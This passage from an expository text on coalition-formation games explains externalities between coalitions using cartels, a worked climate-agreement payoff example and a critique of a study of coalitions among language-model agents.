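and the total for the structure is $\sum_{S \in P} v(S) - |P|(|P|-1)$. The last term is the same for all structures with the same number of coalitions. A planner can therefore run an ordinary CFG search for each possible number, subtract the standardisation cost from each result and keep the best. The difficulty returns if some pairs of coalitions are harder to coordinate than others.

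### Cartels and climate agreements

When the members of a cartel raise their prices, some customers turn to outsiders, so the profits of the two groups are linked. Investigators could look for this effect by comparing outsiders' sales and profits before and after a cartel forms, though they would have to separate it from the effects of other changes in costs and demand.

Cooperation between companies can also hurt outsiders. Michalak and colleagues describe two pharmaceutical companies that develop a drug together and so weaken the competitive position of the rest. They also describe regional satellite operators that join forces and take traffic from operators outside the coalition. Those operators may form their own coalitions to prevent or reduce the loss. In a CFG, the benefit of merging is the same whether or not anyone else has merged, so the model can't represent a merger whose only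 purpose is to respond to another merger.

A climate agreement is one of the clearest cases where a CFG doesn't fit, because carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a cut by any country benefits the others. Suppose each unit of emissions cut is worth 1 to every country, and cutting $a$ units costs a country $a^2/2$. Each unit is then worth $s$ to a coalition of $s$ countries, so each member cuts $s$ units.

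| Three countries | Total cut | Payoff of each country |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 3 | 2.5 each |
| A pair and an outsider | 5 | 3 for each member of the pair, 4.5 for the outsider |
| All together | 9 | 4.5 each |

When two countries form a coalition, they gain 1 in total and the outsider gains 2, even though it still cuts only 1 unit. With three countries, a country that expects the other two to stay together neither gains nor loses by leaving the full agreement. With four, each country gets 8 under the full agreement, but one that leaves gets 9.5 if the other three stay.

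The physical link is well established, but these payoffs are invented. Real countries differ in how much they would gain from lower emissions and how much cuts would cost them, and a modeller has to estimate both. Only a few of the possible coalition structures have ever formed, so most of the values in an international PFG have to come from a model, as they did for the mackerel fishery.

### Coalitions of language-model agents

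Recent work applies coalition theory to AI systems in which several language models work together. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, assume that an agent's performance depends on its teammates and "not on how other coalitions are organized". Each agent $i$ has a score $c_{ik}$ between 0 and 1 for each of three skills: mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. The value of a coalition is the average of its best scores, less a cost of coordination:

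$$v(S) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} \max_{i \in S} c_{ik} - 0.15\,|S|^{1.3}.$$

In one example, one agent has scores of 0.68, 0.30 and 0.40 and another has 0.40, 0.65 and 0.30. The higher scores in each position average 0.58, and subtracting 0.37 for coordination gives the pair a value of 0.21.

They tested six agents, two each using GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all 2024 models. In each round, the agents saw the current coalition structure and said whether they would rather be in a different coalition, and one agent could move. An episode ended when nobody wanted to move or after 30 rounds. They ran 400 episodes for each of six methods.

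Their own method, Coalition-of-Thought, has an agent compare the members' capabilities, likely results and coordination costs before it states a preference. Agents using it formed a stable structure in 73.2% of episodes, compared with 58.4% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 41.8% when agents simply stated a preference. Teams that mixed the three models answered questions more accurately than teams built from only one, scoring 0.81 against 0.68 to 0.76.

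These tests could hardly have revealed an externality. The formula for a coalition's value includes only its members, so regrouping the other agents can't change it. The stability results come from asking agents which of two coalitions they prefer, without prompting them to consider how the remaining agents are organised. Answer accuracy could have revealed an effect, but only if the researchers had kept one coalition the same and regrouped the other agents.

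The stability results are also weak evidence for the formula. With the published scores, every agent would get at least 0.51 alone, but an equal share of a pair's value is at most 0.20, and shares in larger coalitions are even smaller. Under the formula, the only stable structure therefore has all six agents working alone. Yet in one episode that ended in a stable structure, agent 1 had stopped working alone to join agents 2 and 3, so the agents' stated preferences evidently did not follow the formula.

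Guo and colleagues justify placing each agent in only one coalition by citing limits on computing budgets, on requests to a model provider, and on how much text a model can process at once. But if several teams share a budget or a request limit, that limit can create an externality between them unless there is enough capacity for all.

A direct test would put all six agents under a common request limit, keep one pair together and compare the pair's accuracy as the other four regroup, which they can do in 15 ways. Detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 70% between two arrangements would take about 290 questions in each, by the usual statistical standards. Guo and colleagues ran 400 episodes for each method, so such a test would be feasible.

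The way developers measure a team's value can also hide an externality. Guo and colleagues describe two 2025 systems, Shapley-Coop and DAO-Agent, that divide credit among language-model agents in a fixed grand coalition. Calculating a Shapley value also requires values for smaller teams. If a developer finds these by running each small team while the other agents are idle, the results form a CFG by construction, but they may not predict how well a team would do if the other agents were editing the same files or bidding in the same market.

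Similar questions arise in federated learning, where organisations train a shared model without exchanging their raw data. Hospitals that serve different regions might improve their diagnoses without affecting hospitals outside the group, in which case a CFG could be exact. But if competing banks train a better fraud detector together, fraudsters may turn to the banks that were left out. The training method could be the same in both cases, so a modeller has to look at how the members use the model.
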